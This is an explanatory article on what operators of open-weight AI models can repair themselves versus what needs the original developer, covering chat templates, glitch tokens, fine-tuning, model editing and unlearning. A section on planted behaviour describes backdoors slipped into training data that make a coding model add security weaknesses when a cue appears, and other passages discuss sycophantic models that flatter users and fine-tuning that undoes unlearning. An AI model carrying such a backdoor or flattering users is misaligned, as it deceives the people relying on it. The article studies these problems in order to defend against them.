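# Repairing flaws in open-weight AI models: what operators can fix and what needs the developer

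## How an open-weight model is made and where its flaws come from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training. A language model has billions of them, and they determine what text it produces for a given input. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 among the models with open weights but closed training data and training code. The developer is the organisation that originally trained the model. An operator is anyone who runs a downloaded copy, such as a hospital, a software firm or a hobbyist.

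Operators may find that a model gets a fact wrong, writes poorly in some language or flatters its users. An operator can fix some of these flaws in an afternoon with a text editor. Others result from decisions the developer made months before the release, using data the operator has never had. Whether the operator can remove those flaws or has to wait for a corrected version depends a good deal on the stage at which they were introduced.

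### From raw text to a release

Developers start by collecting text from across the internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and adjust the balance of topics and sources, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. These choices affect how the model performs. For example, current systems still do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

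Outsiders learn less about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than about any other stage. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training data, five explained how the developer had acquired it, and two broke it down by language. None broke it down by subject or gave enough detail to rebuild it. The 27 met an average of 5.19 criteria, compared with 16.07 for the other 14, which came with data and code, although part of that gap follows from how the two groups were defined. A missed criterion shows only that the documentation was inadequate, and the developer may still have done the work.

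Disclosure isn't improving over time either. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first model to 3 for V4-Flash. Across the market, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). This makes flaws harder to trace. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that users who see only part of the training data cannot know what biases it introduced.

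Before training, the developer also needs a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are the words and word fragments that the model takes as input. A common word usually gets its own token, while the tokenizer splits a rare one into several. Each token has its own row of numbers in the weights, so the weights no longer fit if an operator swaps in a different tokenizer. The release has to include the tokenizer because the model cannot run without it. The developer usually does not publish the text it used to derive the set of tokens.

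The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how large they are and how information passes between them. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention relates each part of the input to the other parts. In its basic form, attention requires computation that grows with the square of the input's length. DeepSeek redesigned the mechanism for its latest model to reduce this computation. The company estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, at an input of one million tokens, the larger version needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory for earlier text that its predecessor needed. Developers publish the architecture in a configuration file because the operator's software has to rebuild exactly that network before it can load the weights.

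The developer then pre-trains the network. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. Operators normally get the final weights. They do not get the training code (none of Islam and Zaman's 27 open-weight entries supplied it), and they rarely get checkpoints, the copies that the developer saved during training.

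Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct solution in mathematics. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. Post-training takes much less time than pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's model of the same name took about 47 days for pre-training and its follow-up stages, on up to 1,024 graphics processors, and about 9 days for post-training. Developers tend to describe their post-training methods only in outline and withhold the datasets. Some also withhold the base model. Alibaba, for example, never released the one beneath Qwen 3 32B, so an operator who dislikes Alibaba's post-training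 cannot start again from the base model.

The developer uploads the finished model to a hosting site as a folder containing the weights, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template (a short script for formatting conversations), usually with a licence and a description of the model. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 also come with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, but most open-weight models don't. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* for 2025 rated developers of open-weight models higher than developers of closed ones, but still found some of the best-known open-weight developers quite opaque.

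### Why weights cannot take a patch

If a payroll program applies last year's tax rate, a programmer can find the rate in the source code, change one line, rebuild the program and send out the update. Zingg and colleagues note that most security patches also change only a few lines.

Now suppose a language model gives last year's tax rate. No line in the weights holds it. During training the algorithm applies the same small correction everywhere:

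new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a single weight, L is the prediction error on the current batch of text, and η is a small step size. The term ∂L/∂w measures how much that weight contributed to the error. Nearly every weight used in the prediction contributed something, so nearly all of them change. A document about tax rates therefore slightly changes a vast number of weights, each of which is also shaped by countless documents on other subjects, such as cooking or contract law. Changing a few weights by hand to correct the tax rate may disturb something unrelated, and nobody can predict what.

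A compiled program is also an unreadable mass of numbers, but programmers can work from its source code instead. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data together with its training procedure, and most operators have neither. An operator who had both would still need to do a full training run, and Zingg and colleagues add that a repeated run would almost certainly produce different weights, because large-scale training is not deterministic.

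They conclude that retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain that a vulnerability has gone. That strict standard suits security, their subject, because an attacker will look for whatever remains. An operator who wants the model to give a correct tax rate may settle for less. Researchers have also developed ways to locate and change small groups of weights directly, known as model editing, but they disagree about how well these work. The general difficulty of changing what a model has learned is not controversial. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially alter afterwards.

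### Flaws by stage

| Source of the flaw | Everyday example | Where the flaw sits |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | The assistant carries on the user's message instead of answering it, because the chat template leaves out a marker | Text files next to the weights |
| Post-training | The assistant praises a hopeless business plan, or refuses to explain how to kill weeds | Weights, as the developer's last training stages left them |
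| Pre-training data | The assistant writes clumsy Swahili, because the training text contained little of it | Weights, spread throughout |
| Tokenizer | The assistant miscounts the letters in a word, because it receives the word as one or two fragments | The vocabulary and the weights that match it |
| Architecture | The assistant becomes slow and expensive on a very long court file | The plan of the network and all the weights trained to fit it |

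Pre-training flaws come from the data, the tokenizer or the architecture. Each kind is hard to correct for different reasons, but all of them arise before any step the operator can easily redo.

A flaw can come from more than one stage of making a model. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to others' opinions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, running each with and without the chat template. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour, which rules out packaging as the source. Larger models gave more weight to a professor's opinion relative to the user's. This was already present in the base models, so it came from pre-training. A tendency to discount flagged sources appeared only after post-training. An operator who wanted to correct the whole pattern would have to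 address both stages.

### Packaging faults, which anyone can fix

A language model takes in a single string of text. The chat template turns a conversation into that string and marks where the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. The model learns one particular format in post-training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that performance drops significantly with the wrong template or none. Users can mistake this formatting error for a lack of ability in the model.

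vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such fault from start to finish. vLLM is an open-source program for running models, and the article's author used it to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test consisted of 4,000 requests, many of which called for the model to use a tool, that is, to send a structured command to another program. On Moonshot's own service the model made 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM it made 218.

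The main cause was that vLLM passed on only the settings that the template's code declared by name, so it dropped the setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply. Without the marker, the model went on writing the conversation. A second fault, in the handling of empty messages, put stray code into the prompt. Moonshot corrected the template and the configuration file without changing the weights, and valid calls rose to 971 (1,007 in the article's table).

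Over 300 calls still failed. In some, the model had called tools that were not listed in the request, which is a defect of the model itself. Moonshot's own service uses the same weights, but an extra component hides the defect by blocking such calls.

The developer changed the files in that case, but someone else could have. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Daniel and Michael (2025), in *Fine-tune gpt-oss with Unsloth*, compared the chat template with OpenAI's own formatting library, found several discrepancies and published corrected copies. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, a user proposed that the smaller gpt-oss model's template stop listing an output channel meant for tools when a request contains no tools. The user reported that accuracy rose from 3.1% to 41.4% on one test but fell by 6.1 points on another, which gives credit for making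 no tool call.

Packaging faults can also arise after the developer has finished. A user's report titled *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* traced the odd behaviour of a Gemma 4 copy to a distribution channel that delivered a cut-down template instead of the full one.

An operator who sees a flaw should first find out whether the model is at fault. Moonshot came to the same view after finding that wrong settings for how the model picks its next token caused a significant portion of the complaints about poor benchmark scores. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company published a set of tests with its official scores for comparison. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. If an operator's copy matches the official scores and still has the flaw, the weights are the more likely cause, and editing text files will not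 help. All the disputes are about flaws in the weights.

### Repair, suppression and the operator's choices

A change to a model repairs a flaw if it removes the flaw from the weights, and suppresses it if the flaw no longer shows in ordinary use but can return. For example, a model has learned an outdated drug dose, an operator trains it further on the correct dose, and it now answers correctly. If the old dose comes back when someone asks in Portuguese, or after more training on an unrelated subject, the operator has only suppressed the error. Repair and suppression can look identical right after the change. Zingg and colleagues cite cases in which light methods of correction left a vulnerability in place and made it harder to detect.

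The developer of a closed model deals with all this centrally. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the April 2025 update excessively sycophantic. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model that Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to replace it.

That operator has four possible responses. The first is to change the weights, through fine-tuning on a small dataset, continued pre-training on a large one, unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) or model editing. The second is to leave the weights alone and filter the model's inputs and outputs. If neither works, the operator can replace the model with a corrected version, if the developer has made one, or with a different model. Finally, the operator can retire the model and run nothing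 in its place.

People disagree about how well these responses work when the flaw comes from pre-training. Some think only the developer can repair it, by training the model again with better data or a better design. Others think operators can repair the weights themselves, using existing methods of further training and editing. A third group cares less about repair because they think an operator can manage a flawed model well enough without changing its weights.

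## The view that only the developer can repair a pre-training flaw

The argument that operators have to wait for the developer has five steps:

1. A model acquires its core knowledge in pre-training.
2. Later training cannot reliably remove what the model acquired there.
3. Correcting a flaw at its source means finding the cause, and that takes the training data.
4. Once someone has found the cause, only a new training run can take it out of the weights.
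5. Only the developer has the data, the recipe and the computing power for that run.

Few people defend all five together. Casper and colleagues support several of them, but they write mainly about preventing misuse and treat finding better ways to remove knowledge from a finished model as an open research problem.

### How well the argument holds

There is good evidence that factual knowledge comes from pre-training. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added questions and answers about some facts to the training text. Doing this during pre-training led the model to memorise more of the facts that the questions did not cover, but doing it during instruction tuning, a post-training stage, did not.

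Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in models' skills increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, such as letting a model use more computation while it answers. If an operator's model reasons poorly, the cause may not be a pre-training flaw.

Removing what a model learned in pre-training is hard. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found behaviours from pre-training harder to remove through post-training than the reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods, and the most resistant methods withstand several hundred steps. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the success rate of attacks on an unlearned model to about 40%.

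But these tests mostly measure whether an attacker can recover the removed knowledge. Less robust removal may be enough for an operator who faces no such attacker and does no further training. Although the results show that removal is fragile, they don't show that repair requires a new training run.

The claim about finding the cause is the weakest. Training data helps, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how that data relates to a model's eventual capabilities, partly because models can infer things from scattered hints. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup. So a developer can have all the data and still not know why its model misbehaves. Repairing a flaw also doesn't always require knowing its cause.

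Better evidence supports the claim that changes made during pre-training last longer. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that filtering the pre-training data resists later fine-tuning better than unlearning does. While training models on filtered text, they also repeatedly adjusted the weights to make medical text harder to predict. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone.

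Even so, a new pre-training run does not guarantee a fix. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering the training data works fairly well for whole scientific fields but poorly for niche topics and for tendencies such as toxicity. They also warn that a developer may discover that the filtering was bad only at the end of a long run, and then have to start again.

Most operators cannot repeat pre-training because they lack the computing power and their own specialist text cannot replace the original data. *Exclusive Unlearning* tested this by training a network from random weights on only the material that the researchers wanted a model to retain. The network scored close to 0% because it never learned basic language.

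An operator that cannot pre-train a model still has alternatives to relying on its original developer. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a fully open model, and the operator can switch to another company's model. Sometimes the operator has data the developer lacks, such as an archive of hospital notes in a minority language.

Despite these objections, operators do depend on the developer in a narrower set of cases, where a flaw is spread throughout the weights and comes from data that only the developer can see. Some pre-training flaws fit this description much better than others.

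### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from a smaller or different collection of text. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training text. Training then barely adjusts the row of numbers that represents the token, and the model can behave erratically when the token appears in a prompt. Researchers call such tokens under-trained tokens or glitch tokens.

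*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found under-trained tokens in every model it tested, typically making up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. They can arise when a tokenizer is built from different data than the model is trained on. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset for both, and the paper confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo v1.7's developers reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data, and their model had 178.

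In January 2025 a member of the forum LessWrong searched for such tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and in R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes how the member took the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, set aside those with non-standard characters, and asked V3 twice to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. V3 often read "Nameeee", with a space in front, as an emoji, an odd symbol or an acronym containing an M. Many of the other failures were words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Some examples were fragments of longer words, such as "CHANTABILITY", which V3 returned as "MERCHANTABILITY".

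The author could only speculate about most of the causes. Some tokens may have been nearly absent from the training text because DeepSeek built the tokenizer from a different dataset. The origin of "Nameeee" remained unknown.

All the odd tokens carried over from V3 to R1, so DeepSeek's own further training had not removed them. A March 2025 update to V3 did not remove them all either. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked the updated model for the length of "Kapunoang", a nine-letter string from the LessWrong post, and it answered 3.

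This looks like strong support for the dependence view, because operators have neither the tokenizer's source text nor the training data. But they can find the faulty tokens from the weights alone. For most models Land and Bartolo simply looked for unusually small rows of input numbers. For models that use the same rows for input and output, they calculated a distance for each token:

d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

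Here e is the token's row, and u is the average row of tokens that were almost certainly absent from training, such as unused placeholders. A small d means that e and u point in nearly the same direction, so the token was probably rare or absent in training. Land and Bartolo then tested the suspected tokens by prompting the model. On OLMo, whose training data is public, these measures correlated closely with how often each token had appeared.

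Tracing a token to its origin does require data. Land and Bartolo did this for StarCoder2, a coding model whose tokenizer data is published. Several long nonsense tokens came from a single document that repeated dummy Latin to demonstrate long variable names in Java. A list of solutions to a word game produced several others, including the Swiss German word for "eastern Swiss German".

An operator can correct most glitch tokens without knowing any of this. Fan and colleagues trained a small add-on, less than 0.1% of the model's size, that switches on only when a glitch token appears in the prompt. It corrected an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens across five models with two to seven billion parameters. The models' average score on a maths test fell only from 31.4 to 31.0, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on the same kind of examples cut it to 25.5.

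*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that leaves the model unchanged. It replaces each glitch token with different tokens that spell the same characters, choosing a combination that the model handles well in tests. This worked for 85.10% of glitch tokens on ten models and broke no normal ones. The method cannot help where no alternative exists, as with 5% of the glitch tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. It is a workaround rather than a repair, because the faulty rows stay in the weights.

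Tang and colleagues use a broad definition of a glitch token, counting any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or measure, which covers 12–20% of the vocabulary. By that definition, Qwen3.6-27B had 31,040 glitch tokens and the later Qwen3.8-27B had 29,451, only about 5% fewer. GlitchPatch fixed 87.5% of those in the later model. An operator who waited for the new release would have gained far less than one who patched the old model. Neither team tested its method on DeepSeek-V3 or R1, which are much larger than the models in either study.

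The operator doesn't have the data and often doesn't know the exact cause of this flaw, but can usually fix it without either. The repair also takes little compute. Tang and colleagues needed at most about two hours per model on eight graphics processors.

### Limits set by the architecture

The operator usually knows the cause of an architectural limit because the developer publishes the architecture. For example, a model's usable context length, the amount of text it can work with at once, is limited because attention takes more computation on long inputs and because the model has only learned to handle inputs about as long as those in its training. An operator can raise the maximum length in the configuration file, but the answers may get worse because training never adjusted the weights for such long distances between words.

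The operator lacks compute. If the attention mechanism is replaced with a more efficient one, the existing weights no longer fit, so the network needs more training. When DeepSeek redesigned its attention mechanism, it pre-trained a new model.

The original data matters less here, because other good text can be used to train the network to work in its new form. Researchers have found ways to convert finished models to a different architecture with much less training than a full run. An operator can also avoid the limit by splitting a long court file into parts, at the risk of missing connections between them.

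### Languages and subjects missing from the data

A missing language is harder to add than a missing subject. During pre-training, learning one language helps a model learn related ones, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites evidence that this improves performance in languages with little text more than later exposure does. An operator who adds a language such as Cebuano after pre-training gets less from the same text than the developer would have.

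The operator also can't easily tell why a model is weak in a language. The training text may have contained little of it, or the developer may have lost some through poor processing. Islam and Zaman cite audits that found mislabelled languages in web collections and filters that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. None of the 14 fully open releases in their own audit gave an adequate breakdown by language, so an outsider would have to sort through the data.

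An operator with enough Cebuano text can start training without knowing why the model lacks the language. The main obstacles are compute and, for many small languages, how little text exists. Waiting for the developer won't help much if the developer has no more text than the operator.

Gaps in subject knowledge are easier to repair because operators often own the relevant documents. Getting the content of those documents into the weights is still hard. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* cites several studies that found it difficult to teach a model specific new knowledge through continued pre-training.

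*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined fine-tuning on the identifier codes of the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of terms for what genes do. The model had 43 codes right before fine-tuning and got 24 of those wrong afterwards, although codes included in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out. In a related test on medical terms, the best predictor of whether the model would learn a fact was whether it already had some hidden trace of it. Fine-tuning therefore works worst on subjects entirely absent from the model's existing knowledge.

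An operator can often put the missing material in the prompt. Casper and colleagues describe a model whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of its training data. The model could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. A company that wants a model to use its product manuals may only need to include them in the prompt.

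Some gaps are deliberate, and these may become harder to fill. Glarou and Jaggi designed their method to stop misuse, but an honest medical company would need twenty times as much fine-tuning text, just as an attacker would.

### False or slanted material throughout the data

A model may never learn a false claim that appears on one web page, but thousands of pages repeating the claim are a bigger problem. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into the training text at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and then forgot some of it. This suggests that a model will retain a falsehood repeated throughout pre-training, even though it would forget an isolated one.

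An operator who notices a false claim can try to correct it with model editing or fine-tuning. A general slant is much harder to correct. For example, a model might consistently describe one side of a border dispute more favourably, even if each of its statements is true. The slant may also affect answers about history, trade and law that the operator never thinks to test. Without the pre-training data, the operator can't check which sources dominated or build a balanced version of it.

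Some evidence also suggests that the mix of pre-training data affects how a model responds to later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pre-trained models on artificial data containing different shares of bad answers, then fine-tuned them to misbehave in one narrow area. As the share of bad answers rose from 32.5% to 100%, misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but barely changed on the easiest. This is weak evidence about real models because the data was artificial and the range of shares was extreme.

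The operator lacks the data, the compute to retrain and a clear view of the cause. The developer has the data and the compute, but may struggle to identify the cause. Filtering for tendencies such as toxicity has had mixed results, which suggests that removing a slant would take more than deleting some obviously biased documents.

### Memorised personal or copyrighted text

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including personal information. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which removing duplicate documents before training reduced this. The general cause is therefore partly understood, and the developer can remove duplicates and the sensitive documents themselves before the next training run.

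An operator can't do that to a finished model, and doesn't have a list of what the model memorised. If a novelist complains that the model reproduces a chapter of their book, the operator can test for that chapter, block it in the output or try to make the model unlearn it. None of these steps shows whether the model also reproduces somebody's medical history.

The operator lacks the data, the compute for a clean training run and the details of what caused the flaw. It needs the developer most when it wants assurance that nothing sensitive remains in the model. It has more options when the concern is a single known passage.

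### Planted behaviour

An attacker who gets documents into the training data can try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. For example, a coding model might normally write secure programs but add a security weakness when the input contains a certain project name. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless somebody happens to use the cue.

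What an operator can do depends heavily on where the backdoor entered. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives more people a chance to insert one. If a redistributor added it, the operator can go back to the developer's original copy, but that doesn't help if the backdoor came from the pre-training data, because every copy has it.

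In that case the operator doesn't have the training data or the compute, doesn't know the cause, and may not know the flaw exists. An operator who tries further training can't confirm that it worked without knowing the cue. The developer can at least search the training data for suspicious documents, but it has to recognise them. If the developer planted the behaviour on purpose, asking it for a repair is pointless, and the operator needs a model from someone else.

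### From most to least dependent on the developer

The ranking below is this reference's own judgement of how much an operator needs the developer's help to remove each flaw from a typical open-weight model, published without its training data.

| Rank | Flaw | Training data | Compute | Knowledge of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted behaviour with an unknown cue | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |
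| 2 | False or slanted material throughout the data | Lacks | Lacks | Mostly lacks |
| 3 | Memorised text | Lacks | Lacks | Knows the general cause, not the passages |
| 4 | Architectural limits | Can use other text | Lacks for a full redesign | Has |
| 5 | A missing language | Sometimes has suitable text | Often lacks | Partly has |
| 6 | A missing subject | Often has suitable text | Often has enough | Usually has enough |
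| 7 | Under-trained tokens | Lacks, but rarely needs it | Has enough | Has enough |

The order depends most on whether the operator can identify the flaw and check that it has gone, so architectural limits come fourth, although a full redesign could cost more than any other change in the table. An operator who insisted on a new architecture would put them first. An operator concerned about only one known passage would move memorised text down to fifth or sixth.

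## The view that operators can repair the weights themselves

Fan and colleagues corrected most glitch tokens in five models without help from the models' developers. Supporters of self-repair think operators can fix many other pre-training flaws the same way, because anyone who has the weights can study them, change them and publish the result.

On 24 July 2026, technology companies made this argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 70 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which programmers around the world can inspect and improve. Open models, they write, "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across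 many teams". They wrote the letter to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models, and they give no example of anyone repairing a model.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already made the same case in more detail, after the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It argued that more people can examine an open model, so more people can find and fix its flaws. But it also warned that people who have built their own versions of a flawed model may be unable to apply a fix, and that AI vulnerabilities can be harder to patch than those in ordinary software.

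The comparison with software is weakest on this last point, because noticing a wrong answer doesn't show which weights to change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on the company's behalf. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biological attacks rather than everyday errors. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories profit from open ones.

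Someone also has to do the repairs. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that three days after the letter, Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed an alliance to share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Google and OpenAI had supported the letter but did not join the alliance.

How far operators can get without the developer depends on the methods available to them.

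### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, an operator writes examples of prompts with the answers it should give. A few hundred may be enough to change the tone of its replies, while a broader change may take tens of thousands. The training program shows the model each prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the desired answer, and adjusts the weights to raise it. The quantity it minimises is

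L = − Σ log p(next answer token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

This is the same next-token objective as in pre-training, except that only the answer counts.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Training it with the usual algorithm takes roughly 128 gigabytes, because the program must also store a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections.

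Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, needs far less memory. The operator freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W is an original matrix, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The operator can keep B and A in a separate file and remove them if the change turns out badly.

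Both forms of fine-tuning work best when the model already has the knowledge it needs but uses it poorly. An operator can teach a model to stop praising bad business plans, or to write in plainer Swahili if it already knows the language reasonably well. Low-rank fine-tuning is less suited to teaching a model large amounts of new material.

Fine-tuning is riskier when the examples contain facts the model doesn't know. Training on them rewards the model for answering confidently without a basis for the answer, and the model may then do the same with other questions. Researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel tested this in 2024 by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the training examples. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the more it made up answers to other questions. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm,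 but largely because the model had not yet learned most of the unfamiliar facts.

An operator can reduce the problem by including examples whose right answer is "I don't know" and facts the model already gets right. In the Gene Ontology experiment, the model lost fewer of the codes it already got right when the training data included them. The operator can't include every fact the model gets right, though, so some losses may go unnoticed.

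### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes a particular fact a model has learned, without a general training run. Suppose a model learned mostly from text written between 2019 and 2022, when Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan. The city is now called Astana again, and an operator wants the model to use that name.

One of the best-known editing methods is ROME, which researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion published in 2022. It treats part of the network as a lookup table. At certain layers a matrix W receives a list of numbers, called a key, that represents the subject of the sentence. The matrix turns the key into another list, called a value, that carries information about the subject. ROME changes W in three steps:

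1. The program runs the model on several sentences that mention Kazakhstan and records the average key, k, that reaches W at the end of the word.
2. It searches for a value, v, that would make the model complete "The capital of Kazakhstan is" with "Astana". The weights stay fixed during this search.
3. It changes W so that k now produces v, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The formula for the last step is

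W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the operator wants and the one the matrix produces now. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying by the inverse of C shifts the change towards inputs that other subjects seldom use.

A small example has two inputs and one output. Let W be (1, 1) and let k, the input for Kazakhstan, be (1, 1), so the matrix returns 2. Suppose the output for "Astana" is 7. Other text uses the first input heavily and the second lightly, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1.25. The gap between 2 and 7 is 5, so the formula adds 5 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (1, 4) to W. The new W is (2, 5), which returns 7 for Kazakhstan.

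Another subject, with the key (2, 0), used to get 2 and now gets 4, although nobody meant to change it. Splitting the change evenly between the two inputs would have been worse, giving that subject 7. ROME reduces this kind of side effect but can't eliminate it.

The edit needs one sentence, a sample of ordinary text and a few minutes or less on one graphics processor once the program has calculated C. It doesn't need the developer's data. The harder part is everything connected to the fact:

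| Question | Correct answer | Should the edit change it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Kazakhstan? | Astana | Yes |
| Where does Kazakhstan's government sit? | Astana | Yes |
| What is the capital of the country where the Baikonur spaceport is? | Astana | Yes |
| What is the capital of Kazakhstan? (in Kazakh) | Astana | Yes |
| Which country has Astana as its capital? | Kazakhstan | Only if the model got it wrong before |
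| What was Kazakhstan's capital called in 2020? | Nur-Sultan | No |
| What is the capital of Uzbekistan? | Tashkent | No |

ROME attached the new answer to the key for "Kazakhstan", but the Baikonur question never mentions Kazakhstan. The model has to infer the country internally, and it may do so after the edited layer, too late to use the correction. The question about 2020 does contain "Kazakhstan", so the edit may make the model answer "Astana" when "Nur-Sultan" is correct.

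Researchers measured such failures in 2023 with RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. The editing methods they tested did not update the related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An operator can also edit the related facts, which is feasible when the edit concerns a capital city and someone lists the facts that depend on it. This is much less feasible for a general slant, which an operator can't write down as a list of false statements.

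Side effects also accumulate. Each edit slightly disturbs what the model has learned about other subjects, and the next edit builds on those disturbed weights. After enough edits, the model can stop writing coherently. Later methods handle this better. MEMIT calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. Its developers used it to make 10,000 edits to a model with six billion parameters. AlphaEdit, from a 2025 paper, changes the weights only in directions that have almost no effect on a sample of knowledge the operator wants to preserve. Both methods do more to reduce damage to unrelated facts than to solve the problem of related ones.

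### Unlearning

An operator who wants a model to stop producing something, such as a memorised chapter of a novel, may not have a correct answer to replace it with. Unlearning instead uses a forget set of examples of the unwanted material and a retain set of examples of text that the model should handle as before.

The forget set doesn't have to come from the original training data. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that practitioners often don't know which documents gave a model an ability, but can still suppress it using other documents that represent it. This counts against the claim that correcting a flaw requires the developer's data.

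The training program looks for weights θ that maximise

L_F(θ) − γ · KL(original outputs, new outputs)

L_F is the model's error on the forget set. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original ones, and γ sets how heavily to penalise that movement. Many older methods work towards this goal in many small steps, checking only a small part of the retain set at each step. These methods need careful tuning and can miss side effects.

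McKinney and colleagues take a few large, carefully aimed steps instead:

new θ = θ + η · G⁻¹ · ∇L_F(θ)

The gradient ∇L_F is the direction that raises the error on the forget set fastest, and η is the step size. The matrix G estimates how strongly each change to the weights would affect the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter those outputs most, much as C⁻¹ did in the Kazakhstan edit. For a model with billions of weights, the full G would be far too large to store, so the method, called K-FADE, approximates it from smaller matrices for each layer.

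The team took eight of these steps on Zephyr-7B-β, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, using a single graphics processor. Four steps targeted material relevant to biological weapons and four targeted material on cyberattacks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons questions | 64.3% | 30.1% |
| Cyberattack questions | 44.7% | 27.7% |
| General knowledge questions | 58.4% | 57.2% |
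| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.91 |

The questions on weapons and cyberattacks have four choices, so random guessing would score 25%. Two older methods reduced dangerous knowledge about as well as K-FADE but changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions more. However, K-FADE also made the model reply with gibberish to some texts that mentioned viruses or hacking, a side effect that a hospital could hardly accept.

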